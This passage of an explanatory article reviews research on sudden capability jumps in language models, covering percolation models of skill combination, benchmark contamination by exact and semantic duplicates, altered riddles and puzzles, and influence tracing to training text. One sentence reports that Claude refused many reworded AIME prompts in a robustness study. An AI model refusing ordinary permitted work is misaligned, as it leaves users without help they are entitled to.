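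Let S be the number of skills and p the chance of a direct link between any two. Then pS is the average number of links per skill. Let γ be the share of skills in the largest connected cluster. A skill is outside the cluster if none of its possible links leads into it, which has a probability of about exp(−pSγ). Therefore

γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ)

If pS is below 1, the only solution is γ = 0, meaning that every cluster contains a negligible share of the skills. Above 1, one giant cluster appears and grows quickly. A task that needs m skills is certainly solvable if all of them are in the giant cluster, so accuracy is at least γ^m:

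| Links per skill | Skills in the largest cluster | Tasks with two skills | Tasks with five skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |

Doubling the number of links from 1.5 to 3 raises the guaranteed accuracy on tasks with five skills from 7% to 74%, even if no individual skill improves.

A thousand skills with three links each have 1,500 direct links, or 0.3% of all pairs. A model that has seen those pairs together could supposedly handle about three quarters of the 8 trillion sets of five. That estimate depends almost entirely on transitivity, the assumption that if a model can combine A with B and B with C, it can also combine A with C. The soft-prompt experiments contradict this assumption in at least one setting. Each new digit skill combined well with the familiar operations,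 but the new skills failed with each other, even though any two of them had a familiar partner in common.

Nayak and Varshney also arrange skills in levels, with advanced skills depending on simpler ones. Each level has its own threshold. Accuracy improves gradually on a task that draws on many neighbouring levels, because it averages over many thresholds. On a task that draws on two or three widely separated levels, accuracy rises, stays flat and rises again. These curves are calculated from the model, not measured. They also assume that parameters and training text grow together, so they fit the Chinchilla results better than the GPT-3 series, as coverage does.

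### A made-up language with a predicted threshold

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on a small transformer. Percolation is the sudden appearance of a large connected cluster as links are added at random. Their artificial language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes, such as humans. A sentence was valid only if its entities and properties belonged together, so a man could be tall but a telephone could not walk. Each entity appeared with about 15% of the properties in its class. The model had to write sentences freely, put scrambled sentences in order, and build sentences around given words.

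Learning had three phases. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its results on the two narrower tasks jumped soon afterwards. It still chose descriptive properties correctly at close to the chance rate of 10%. At around 10,000 steps, it began to improve on these and reached 30 to 35%. The researchers estimate that remembering pairs it had seen could give an accuracy of at most 20%, so the model must have inferred new pairs from the classes.

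In the percolation account, an entity and a property are linked if they appear together in the training text, and the model can infer an unseen pair once a chain of these links connects the two. This resembles the chains of swaps in k-coverage. With E entities and K properties, a large connected cluster forms once the text contains about √(E × K) different pairs. For one class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

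The account predicts that four times as many properties should require twice as much training, and this held for choosing descriptive properties. For putting scrambled descriptive sentences in order, the training needed grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but suggest that the model also has to learn a separate procedure for ordering words.

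The prediction and the experiment agree on how the threshold moves, but not on where it lies. All ten classes together should need only about 4,000 different pairs, and the model had probably read far more than that after 10,000 steps. Perhaps it needs to see each pair many times before it learns the link. The experiment also varied the amount of training on a model of fixed size, so it doesn't show that adding parameters would produce the same jump.

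### Sudden wholes from gradual parts

The simplest way to estimate accuracy on a task is to multiply the success rates of the skills it needs. If a task needs five skills that succeed independently, raising each from 60% to 90% raises accuracy on the task from 8% to 59%. This is the exact-match formula with skills in place of tokens, so it too can't make a slow improvement fast. When one skill lags behind the others, accuracy on the task rises when that skill improves. With four skills at 95%, raising the fifth from 5% to 90% raises accuracy from 4% to 73%.

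Multiplying a model's accuracies on separate skills can't explain combined results that fall far below the product. LLaMA-2, for example, scored 15% on pairs of skills that it showed separately 87% of the time. In such cases the model lacks something beyond the individual skills, whether a link between two particular skills or a general ability to combine them. If the model gains this quickly with scale, its accuracy on the combined task can jump while its accuracy on each skill stays level.

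To distinguish the two explanations for GPT-3's arithmetic, one could test single-digit sums, carrying and digit alignment separately at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. If the product of those accuracies jumps along with accuracy on whole sums, improvement in the separate skills explains the jump. If the smaller model was already reliable at each skill, it lacked a way to combine them.

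## Test questions that resemble training examples

Testing skills separately or together is informative only if the questions are new to the model. Benchmark contamination occurs when training text includes test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks, based on an exact-match search of 45.6 terabytes of text.

A training example can also help without copying the question. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Training examples can resemble this exercise in several ways:

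- An exact duplicate repeats the exercise word for word, apart from formatting.
- A semantic duplicate shares its underlying problem or solution but not its wording. One real example asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same method solves the MBPP exercise.
- Practice on the same kind of task could be any other short Python exercise with a solution, such as reversing the vowels in a word.
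- An article on how computers store numbers in binary is merely similar in topic.

### How much exact copies help

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added copies of the MATH test set, with solutions, to web text and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on the mixture. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed near that of models trained without any, but at about 100 copies it jumped to nearly its maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to practically zero because the models had only memorized the solutions.

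Exact copies can therefore produce a sharp rise, but this one came from adding copies, not from scale. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied scale as well. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text and gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's group recommends:

| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | After 4 copies | After 12 copies |
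|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% |

Parameters and training text grow together here, but more parameters increase the gain from having copies of test questions in the training text, while more text reduces it. With 7 billion training tokens for every model, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters and by 20 points at 1.6 billion. At 124 million parameters, lengthening the text from about 5 to 37 billion tokens cut the gain from twelve copies from 18 points to nothing measurable.

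Language models can forget test questions they saw earlier in training. In OLMo-7B, four copies of each question in the training data raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but training for another 13% of the remaining run removed most of that gain. Bordt's group found that a small model could forget questions it had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), however, reports a similar experiment in which the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after much further training.

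### The search of OLMo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates in the public training data of OLMo 3:

1. They took all of the fine-tuning data, which turn the basic text predictor into an assistant, and 1% of the earlier training text, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. A separate network turned each text and each test item into a list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction.
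3. For each test item, the researchers picked 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of each of five datasets.
4. A Gemini model judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked those it flagged.

They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for 100% of the MBPP exercises. They also found that one of the fine-tuning datasets contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The OLMo team has since corrected this.

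Standard filters missed nearly all the semantic duplicates because they look for shared strings, such as 13 words in a row. Spiesberger's group reproduced the filters described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and OLMo 3, along with several other methods. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

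Some developers now also compare training examples and test questions by meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes combining exact matching with a semantic comparison of 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items. Comparing sets this small is far easier than checking trillions of tokens. Outsiders can search only the training text that developers publish, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

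The figures of 76% and 100% depend on a broad definition of a match. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the problems were different but used the same algorithm, and only 15% of pairs were nearly verbatim. The judge also compared tasks without checking solutions. It matched an MBPP exercise on the volume of a sphere with C code that gives the wrong volume, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.

False matches are also a concern for MBPP. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. With 100 candidates, an exercise without any duplicates would get four or five false matches, so the 100% figure relies heavily on the second judge. Counting only the closest match reduces this problem, and that match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP exercises and 28% of CodeForces problems. These figures could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the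 search covered only 1% of the earlier training text.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the puzzles.

They also tested the model on a control benchmark from a related area. If accuracy rises on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where they tried several versions:

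| Benchmark and training examples | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
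| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR items were long murder mysteries with two suspects. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same logical outlines, sometimes changing details that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both halves.

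The model did no better on mysteries whose duplicates it had seen in training than on unseen mysteries. For an unseen mystery, duplicates of the other mysteries only provide practice on the same kind of task. All the stories come from outlines with branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts, and the model may have learned how to use that common structure.

Training on exact duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy, but training on semantic duplicates helped little or not at all. One version of the semantic duplicates shuffled the clues, replaced categories (colours with shapes, for instance) and paraphrased the text. Training on it lowered accuracy to 28%, perhaps because the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. The split into seen and unseen puzzles is also unreliable here, since OLMo 3 had already trained on copies of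 about half the puzzles.

On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mostly with the seen exercises, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with seen and unseen exercises. The semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP itself, so this generalization wasn't shallow. The new solutions had a comment above each line, which may have taught the model something about programming in general. The 7-point gain on unseen MBPP exercises could be chance, since each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

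### Two weak controls

To check whether any text on the same topic would help, the researchers fine-tuned on the training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the test items, excluding duplicates. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP, and it fell on ZebraLogic.

This is a weak test for MuSR because even the most similar examples had a similarity of only about 0.4, and OLMo 3's fine-tuning data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. MBPP had much closer neighbours, but the difference in accuracy on unseen exercises was too small to be conclusive (48.8% with those neighbours and 53.6% with semantic duplicates).

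The control benchmarks are a bigger problem for the claim that generalization was shallow. OLMo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing scores about 24%. A model could get better at following a detective story and still solve almost none of these harder mysteries, so a score that stays near chance is poor evidence that nothing transferred. ARC Challenge is also a poor test of transfer, because its science questions have little to do with logic grids.

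Spiesberger's group acknowledges both weaknesses and recommends choosing a control on which the model scores well above chance. HumanEval was the only control that tested a closely related skill at a suitable level, and the gains did transfer to it. The MuSR results are good evidence of generalization within a benchmark, but not that generalization is limited to that benchmark.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

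The first experiments used only duplicates as training data. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. Of the 0.1% of texts most similar to a given MBPP exercise, about 40% were real duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three base models, which had not yet been turned into assistants, on 10,000 examples from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. In one run, four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries replaced 500 of the ordinary examples. In another, exact copies did. These are the results on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data:

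| Model | Before | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Guessing between two suspects gives 50% accuracy, so a small share of duplicates raised OLMo 3 from chance to clearly above it. Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 percentage points over ordinary data in all three models, but the effect was less stable in OLMo 3 than in the Qwen models. After five passes, duplicates gave OLMo 3 no advantage, and part of the later gap arose because accuracy in the run on ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

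The duplication rate is realistic for each mystery on its own, but duplicating 125 of them at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training examples. The rate is also that of simple programming exercises, which many people have written. The search found only a few duplicates per CodeForces problem and none for MuSR.

### Training on the test task

Training on examples that resemble test questions can raise a model's scores even if none of them duplicates a test question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as using any knowledge about a test to prepare a model for it. For example, developers may mix questions and answers into the training text, or select text that improves benchmark scores. The researchers consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to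 compare.

They tested 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × R

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the training computation, and c marks the point where accuracy starts to rise. R is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

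To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared on both benchmarks. The Pythia models, which had all scored at chance on MMLU, followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 after fine-tuning.

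Leaked MMLU questions probably don't explain the original gap. The usual method for scoring ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compares the probabilities of the full answers, and newer models had no advantage with this method. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, a gap of similar size appeared. It closed after the same multiple-choice practice.

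The correction was less complete on some harder tests. It removed the gap on MuSR and GPQA, but reduced it by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. The practice material was less suitable for MMLU Pro and MATH. For instance, MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four.

### What practice did to the jump on MMLU

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested only the older models, at several stages of the extra training. Before that training, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10^22 FLOPs, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, it began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line against the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before the extra training and 95% after it. The results for GSM8K were similar.

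This helps explain why accuracy on MMLU stays flat at 25% before it rises, which the scoring rule and match margins did not. Like Du's group, Dominguez-Olmedo's team found that the jump remained under the Brier score. But when they scored MMLU by the probabilities of the full answers, performance improved more smoothly with scale. The smaller models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't yet use it to choose a letter. Training on about 30 million tokens of questions from other tests is unlikely to have taught them MMLU's 57 subjects.

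The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the practice material, about 200 million tokens of mathematics, could have taught the smaller models to solve such problems, not just how to present an answer. If it did, the result shows that the threshold depends on the training text, but not that the models could already solve the problems before this practice.

### Has the growth of training text caused sharp rises?

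Spiesberger's group notes that the amount of training text has grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and hypothesizes that an increase in semantic duplicates explains part of the progress on reasoning benchmarks. If models work partly by approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati argues, training on more examples that closely resemble the test questions should raise accuracy.

Duplicates of test questions in the training text could make accuracy rise sharply with scale. Suppose each test question is duplicated on average once per trillion tokens. In a text of D tokens, the share of questions with at least one duplicate is 1 − exp(−D/10^12), which is 3% for 30 billion tokens, 26% for 300 billion and 95% for 3 trillion. If one duplicate were enough for the model to answer correctly, accuracy would rise just as steeply.

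Both assumptions could be wrong. Some questions have many more duplicates than others, and easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have one, so accuracy would rise over a wider range of scales. A single duplicate may also have little effect when the training text is long. Ten times as much text from the same sources contains about ten times as many duplicates, but duplicates still make up the same share of the text, and Bordt's results suggest that the model would forget many of them.

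Practice on the task is a more plausible explanation for a sharp rise in accuracy, because it doesn't require the training text to include a similar question for each test question. A larger text contains more multiple-choice questions, and a model may need a certain number of them to learn the format. Dominguez-Olmedo's team allows for this possibility in its causal analysis. But the team varied the amount of practice by fine-tuning models that were already trained, and couldn't measure how much practice the models' original training text had contained.

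The experiments show that duplicates and practice can raise accuracy from chance, and that practice can change where the rise begins. Nobody has shown that any of the published jumps happened because a larger training text added duplicates or practice. That explanation is ruled out for GPT-3's arithmetic, as coverage was, although the larger models may have learned more from the same duplicates.

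A direct test would train models on increasing amounts of text from one corpus, with and without the semantic duplicates and practice questions. If larger training sets cause a jump in accuracy because they contain more of these examples, the jump should shrink or occur at a larger scale when the examples are removed. Removing them would be difficult because standard filters miss most semantic duplicates.

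## Altered problems and answers traced to the training text

Removing every passage related to a test question from the training text is rarely practical, but two other tests work on models that are already trained. One changes a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, while the reasoning needed stays the same or gets simpler. The other searches the training text for the sources of a model's answer.

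### Familiar problems with new answers

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, and a model that still mentions the horse's name is probably drawing on the original riddle.

An early study of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as spatial questions with rotated directions. GPT-4 and other models did much worse under the new rules, but usually better than chance. They had some general ability at these tasks, though less than their ordinary scores suggested.

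In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) rewrote 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. In one of the classics, a condemned man must choose among three rooms, and the safe one holds lions that haven't eaten in three years and so must be dead. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten in three days. One model still chose the lions and said they would be dead or too weak to attack. The researchers call it "phantom recall" when a model repeats a stock solution that no longer fits.

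The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five open models scored between 22% and 50%. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons at length before it answers, and it solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed while missing only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Prompts that told the open models to read the puzzle twice and not to use memorized solutions raised their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, so some of the errors came from how the models approached the puzzle rather than from an inability to solve it.

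### Riddles without the trick

The clearest results from 2026 come from riddles like the one about the cowboy. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They asked each of nine models every question ten times. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. In about 91% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle contained a trick.

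The researchers also measured how well each model remembered the originals, by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles | Originals recited almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
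| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

The recall test is better evidence of retrieval than the drop in accuracy. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The effect was modest. For a model with a 50% chance of solving either version, one standard deviation more recall would raise its chance to 59% on the original and lower it to 43% on the altered version.

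But a model that remembers a riddle doesn't have to answer an altered version from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same number of original riddles, and Gemini still solved most of the altered versions. Gemini almost never looked for a trick in them, while Opus did in about three quarters of its answers. Nobody has shown why the two models differ.

All nine models answered without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment shows what they do when they answer quickly. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o suggests that more reasoning would help. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

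### Altered problems at more than one size

Most of these experiments compare finished products from different companies, so they reveal little about the effect of scale. To test whether recall explains a sharp rise, researchers would have to give the altered problems to every model in a series of increasing size. If accuracy on the original problems jumped at some size while accuracy on the altered ones stayed flat, the larger model would probably be recalling answers. If both jumped together, memorized answers could not fully explain the rise.

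*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% when the rules contradicted ordinary knowledge, and the larger model's fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Both kept about 55% of their original accuracy. The larger model was better by 10.6 percentage points under the ordinary rules and by 5.2 points under the new ones, so only part of its advantage depended on familiar rules. Results from only two sizes can't show whether accuracy rose sharply with scale under either set of rules.

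### Is the altered problem harder?

The main objection to these tests is that the change may make a problem harder or less clear. Suppose a model scores 95% on the originals and 60% on the altered versions, which is roughly how o3 did on the puzzles. At least three quite different models would produce these scores:

| Originals it answers from memory | Effect of memory on the altered versions | Accuracy when it works the problem out |
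|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | None | 60% |
| 35% | Always misleads it | 92% |
| None | None | 95% on originals, 60% on altered versions |

The first model gets most of its score from memorized answers. The second is good at solving problems but too often gives a memorized answer instead. The third recalls no answers, and the altered versions are harder for it. A drop in accuracy isn't enough on its own to tell the three apart.

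Ambiguous wording is a problem in *Phantom Recall*. One classic puzzle asks for the chance that three ants on the corners of a triangle will collide if each picks a direction at random. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude answered 75%, the solution to the original. In its explanation, one model treated the phrase as meaning "randomly pick a direction". A careful person might also think the writer had made a mistake.

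Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded variants when a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended, and they turned 43 of the more open-ended ones into questions with a narrower choice of answers. They also write that models did worse than humans on the variants, but in the human evaluation they describe, three people graded the models' answers rather than solving the puzzles themselves, so it can't measure how hard the variants are for people.

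Fascendini and colleagues also gave the riddles to a hundred adults, who got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, the reverse of the models' pattern. So the altered riddles are not harder in general. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the comparison doesn't show whether people who know the originals by heart would make the same mistakes as the models.

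The main scoring also accepted alternative answers that made logical sense, and the models' accuracy still fell when only the intended answers counted. A few judgements are debatable. For example, the expected answer to "when is the end of Christmas?" is 25 December, so someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas would be marked wrong.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* controlled for misunderstanding with a comprehension check, which asked simple questions about the changed rules. GPT-4 usually passed it, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain most of its errors. But understanding new rules doesn't guarantee applying them well, just as a person can know the layout of a rearranged keyboard and still type badly on it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) changed the rules of arithmetic in problems from the MATH benchmark, for instance by putting addition before multiplication, so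 that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. The study first checked 500 problems and removed 28 that had no solution.

An extra step of reasoning can lower accuracy sharply even when the model has no memorized answer to recall. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly generated short programs whose output depends on an input x and another value r. In the easier version, the model was given r and had to work out the output for a given x. In the harder version, it was shown one earlier output and had to infer r from it, then work out what the output would have been with a different x. Accuracy fell by 25 to 40% on the harder version for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, although both versions used the same code.

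The variants in *Reasoning or Reciting?* don't have this extra step. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that a model can treat the changed rule as a new input and solve the problem in the usual way. Hidden difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation there, though practice with the ordinary rule still gives a model an advantage on the original task.

The evidence that models answer from memory is strongest when several controls support it. In the riddle experiment, people found the altered versions easier, most of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there, and those errors were more common when the model could recite the original. *Phantom Recall* has good examples of the second kind of evidence but lacks the other two. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes other re-tests in which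 researchers controlled for contamination and attributed only part of the drop in accuracy to memorization.

### When accuracy barely falls

Some recent drops in accuracy are small. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) put new names and numbers into 100 templates made from GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.8 for Gemma 3. These models can't have relied mainly on memorized final answers, unless the new versions were also in their training text. According to the study, that possibility can't be ruled out because the templates come from a public benchmark.

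Changing a problem's numbers also leaves its method unchanged, so a model that has seen many worked solutions to problems about sharing out apples could follow one of them and put in the new quantities. That is more useful than remembering a single answer, but the model is still swapping familiar parts. Steady accuracy on such a test therefore does not by itself establish a new ability in the strict sense.

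Changing only the form of a question does even less to rule out recall. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Most frontier models coped well, although Claude refused many of the transformed prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The correct answers didn't change, so a model that recognized a problem could still have recalled its answer.

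Robustness can even be a sign of pattern matching. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that models became more robust to perturbations after they were trained to write out intermediate results less often. Their final answers were better than their derivations, and the researchers concluded that the models were relying on pattern recognition instead of working through the steps.

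The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a similar weakness in tests of whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. Newer models solve many of the standard versions but still make mistakes after minor changes.

### Comparing answers with counts in the training text

Altered problems show memorization only indirectly, through the mistakes a model makes on them. When the training text is public, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities follow what the text contains. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, made this check on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text of about 207 billion tokens.

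Their task-gram measure looks for connections between phrases in a question and phrases in its answer:

1. They collect pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question (s_x) and one from its correct answer (s_y). In translation, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent.
2. They count how often both phrases occur in the same training document and divide by the number of times s_x occurs: P(s_y | s_x) = C(s_x, s_y) / C(s_x).
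3. They record the probability that the model gives to s_y when it appears in the correct answer.
4. They rank all the pairs by each of these two numbers and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

If the question phrase occurs 10,000 times and shares a document with the answer phrase 300 times, the estimate in step 2 is 3%. A high correlation means that the model tends to assign high probability to answers that often appear near the question's words in the training text. Wang's group calls this distributional memorization, which doesn't require the model to repeat a passage word for word.

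The infinity-gram measure finds the longest run of tokens directly before a given token that also occurs in the training text, then calculates how often the given token comes next. If "the capital of Burkina Faso is" occurs 40 times and "Ouagadougou" follows 36 times, the estimate is 90%. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that about 89% of the matches on TriviaQA were at most five tokens long. The measure therefore misses most connections between an answer and the earlier parts of the question.

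The task-gram results differ by type of task:

| Task | Correlation with the training text | Change as the models grow |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 at its strongest | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, factual subjects | Above 0.25 at its strongest | Correlation falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Weaker for short phrases | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never share a training document |
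| GSM8K | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

On trivia questions, larger models were more accurate and followed the training text more closely, which is consistent with their storing more facts. Translation also improved with size, but larger models more often produced combinations of phrases that were absent from the training text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transferred translation skills between languages.

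The result for mathematics is much weaker than the one for translation. The researchers define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so any model whose probabilities don't follow the counts appears to generalize, even if it is only guessing. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there are few correct answers to explain. The falling correlation on MMLU is also hard to interpret, since Shao's group found that Pythia models stay near chance on that test.

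The result also depends on the measure, since by the infinity-gram measure larger models followed the training text less closely, even on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues tracked this measure during the training of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose mainly after the peak. Learning which words follow a short phrase is evidently not enough to answer trivia questions. This is compatible with the task-gram result, because a model could keep learning longer-range connections after learning the short ones.

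Because correlations don't show that particular documents caused an answer, Wang's group estimated how much training on a document would reduce the loss on a test answer. They did this by comparing, at several checkpoints, the parameter changes that training on the document and training on the answer would produce. The estimated effect of relevant documents was largest for TriviaQA and smallest for translation. As the models grew, it rose slightly for TriviaQA and fell for translation and MMLU.

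### Documents with the answer and documents with the method

A more detailed search can rank individual documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, and linear equations.

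The influence of a document is the effect that giving it slightly more weight in training would have on the model's answer. Retraining the model for every document would be impossible, so the researchers estimated the effect:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

L is the loss on the document, f is the log probability of the answer, and ∇L and ∇f are their gradients. H is the curvature of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss on the training text rises when the parameters change. H is too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers approximated it with EK-FAC. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

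They ranked 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for every question, then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential ones:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For mathematical questions, the researchers also counted cases where the steps appeared in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

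The influential documents often showed a method instead. The top 100 documents included formulas or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. The function works for any two points that aren't on a vertical line, whereas a document that gives the slope between (2, 1) and (6, 9) as 2 helps with only one question.

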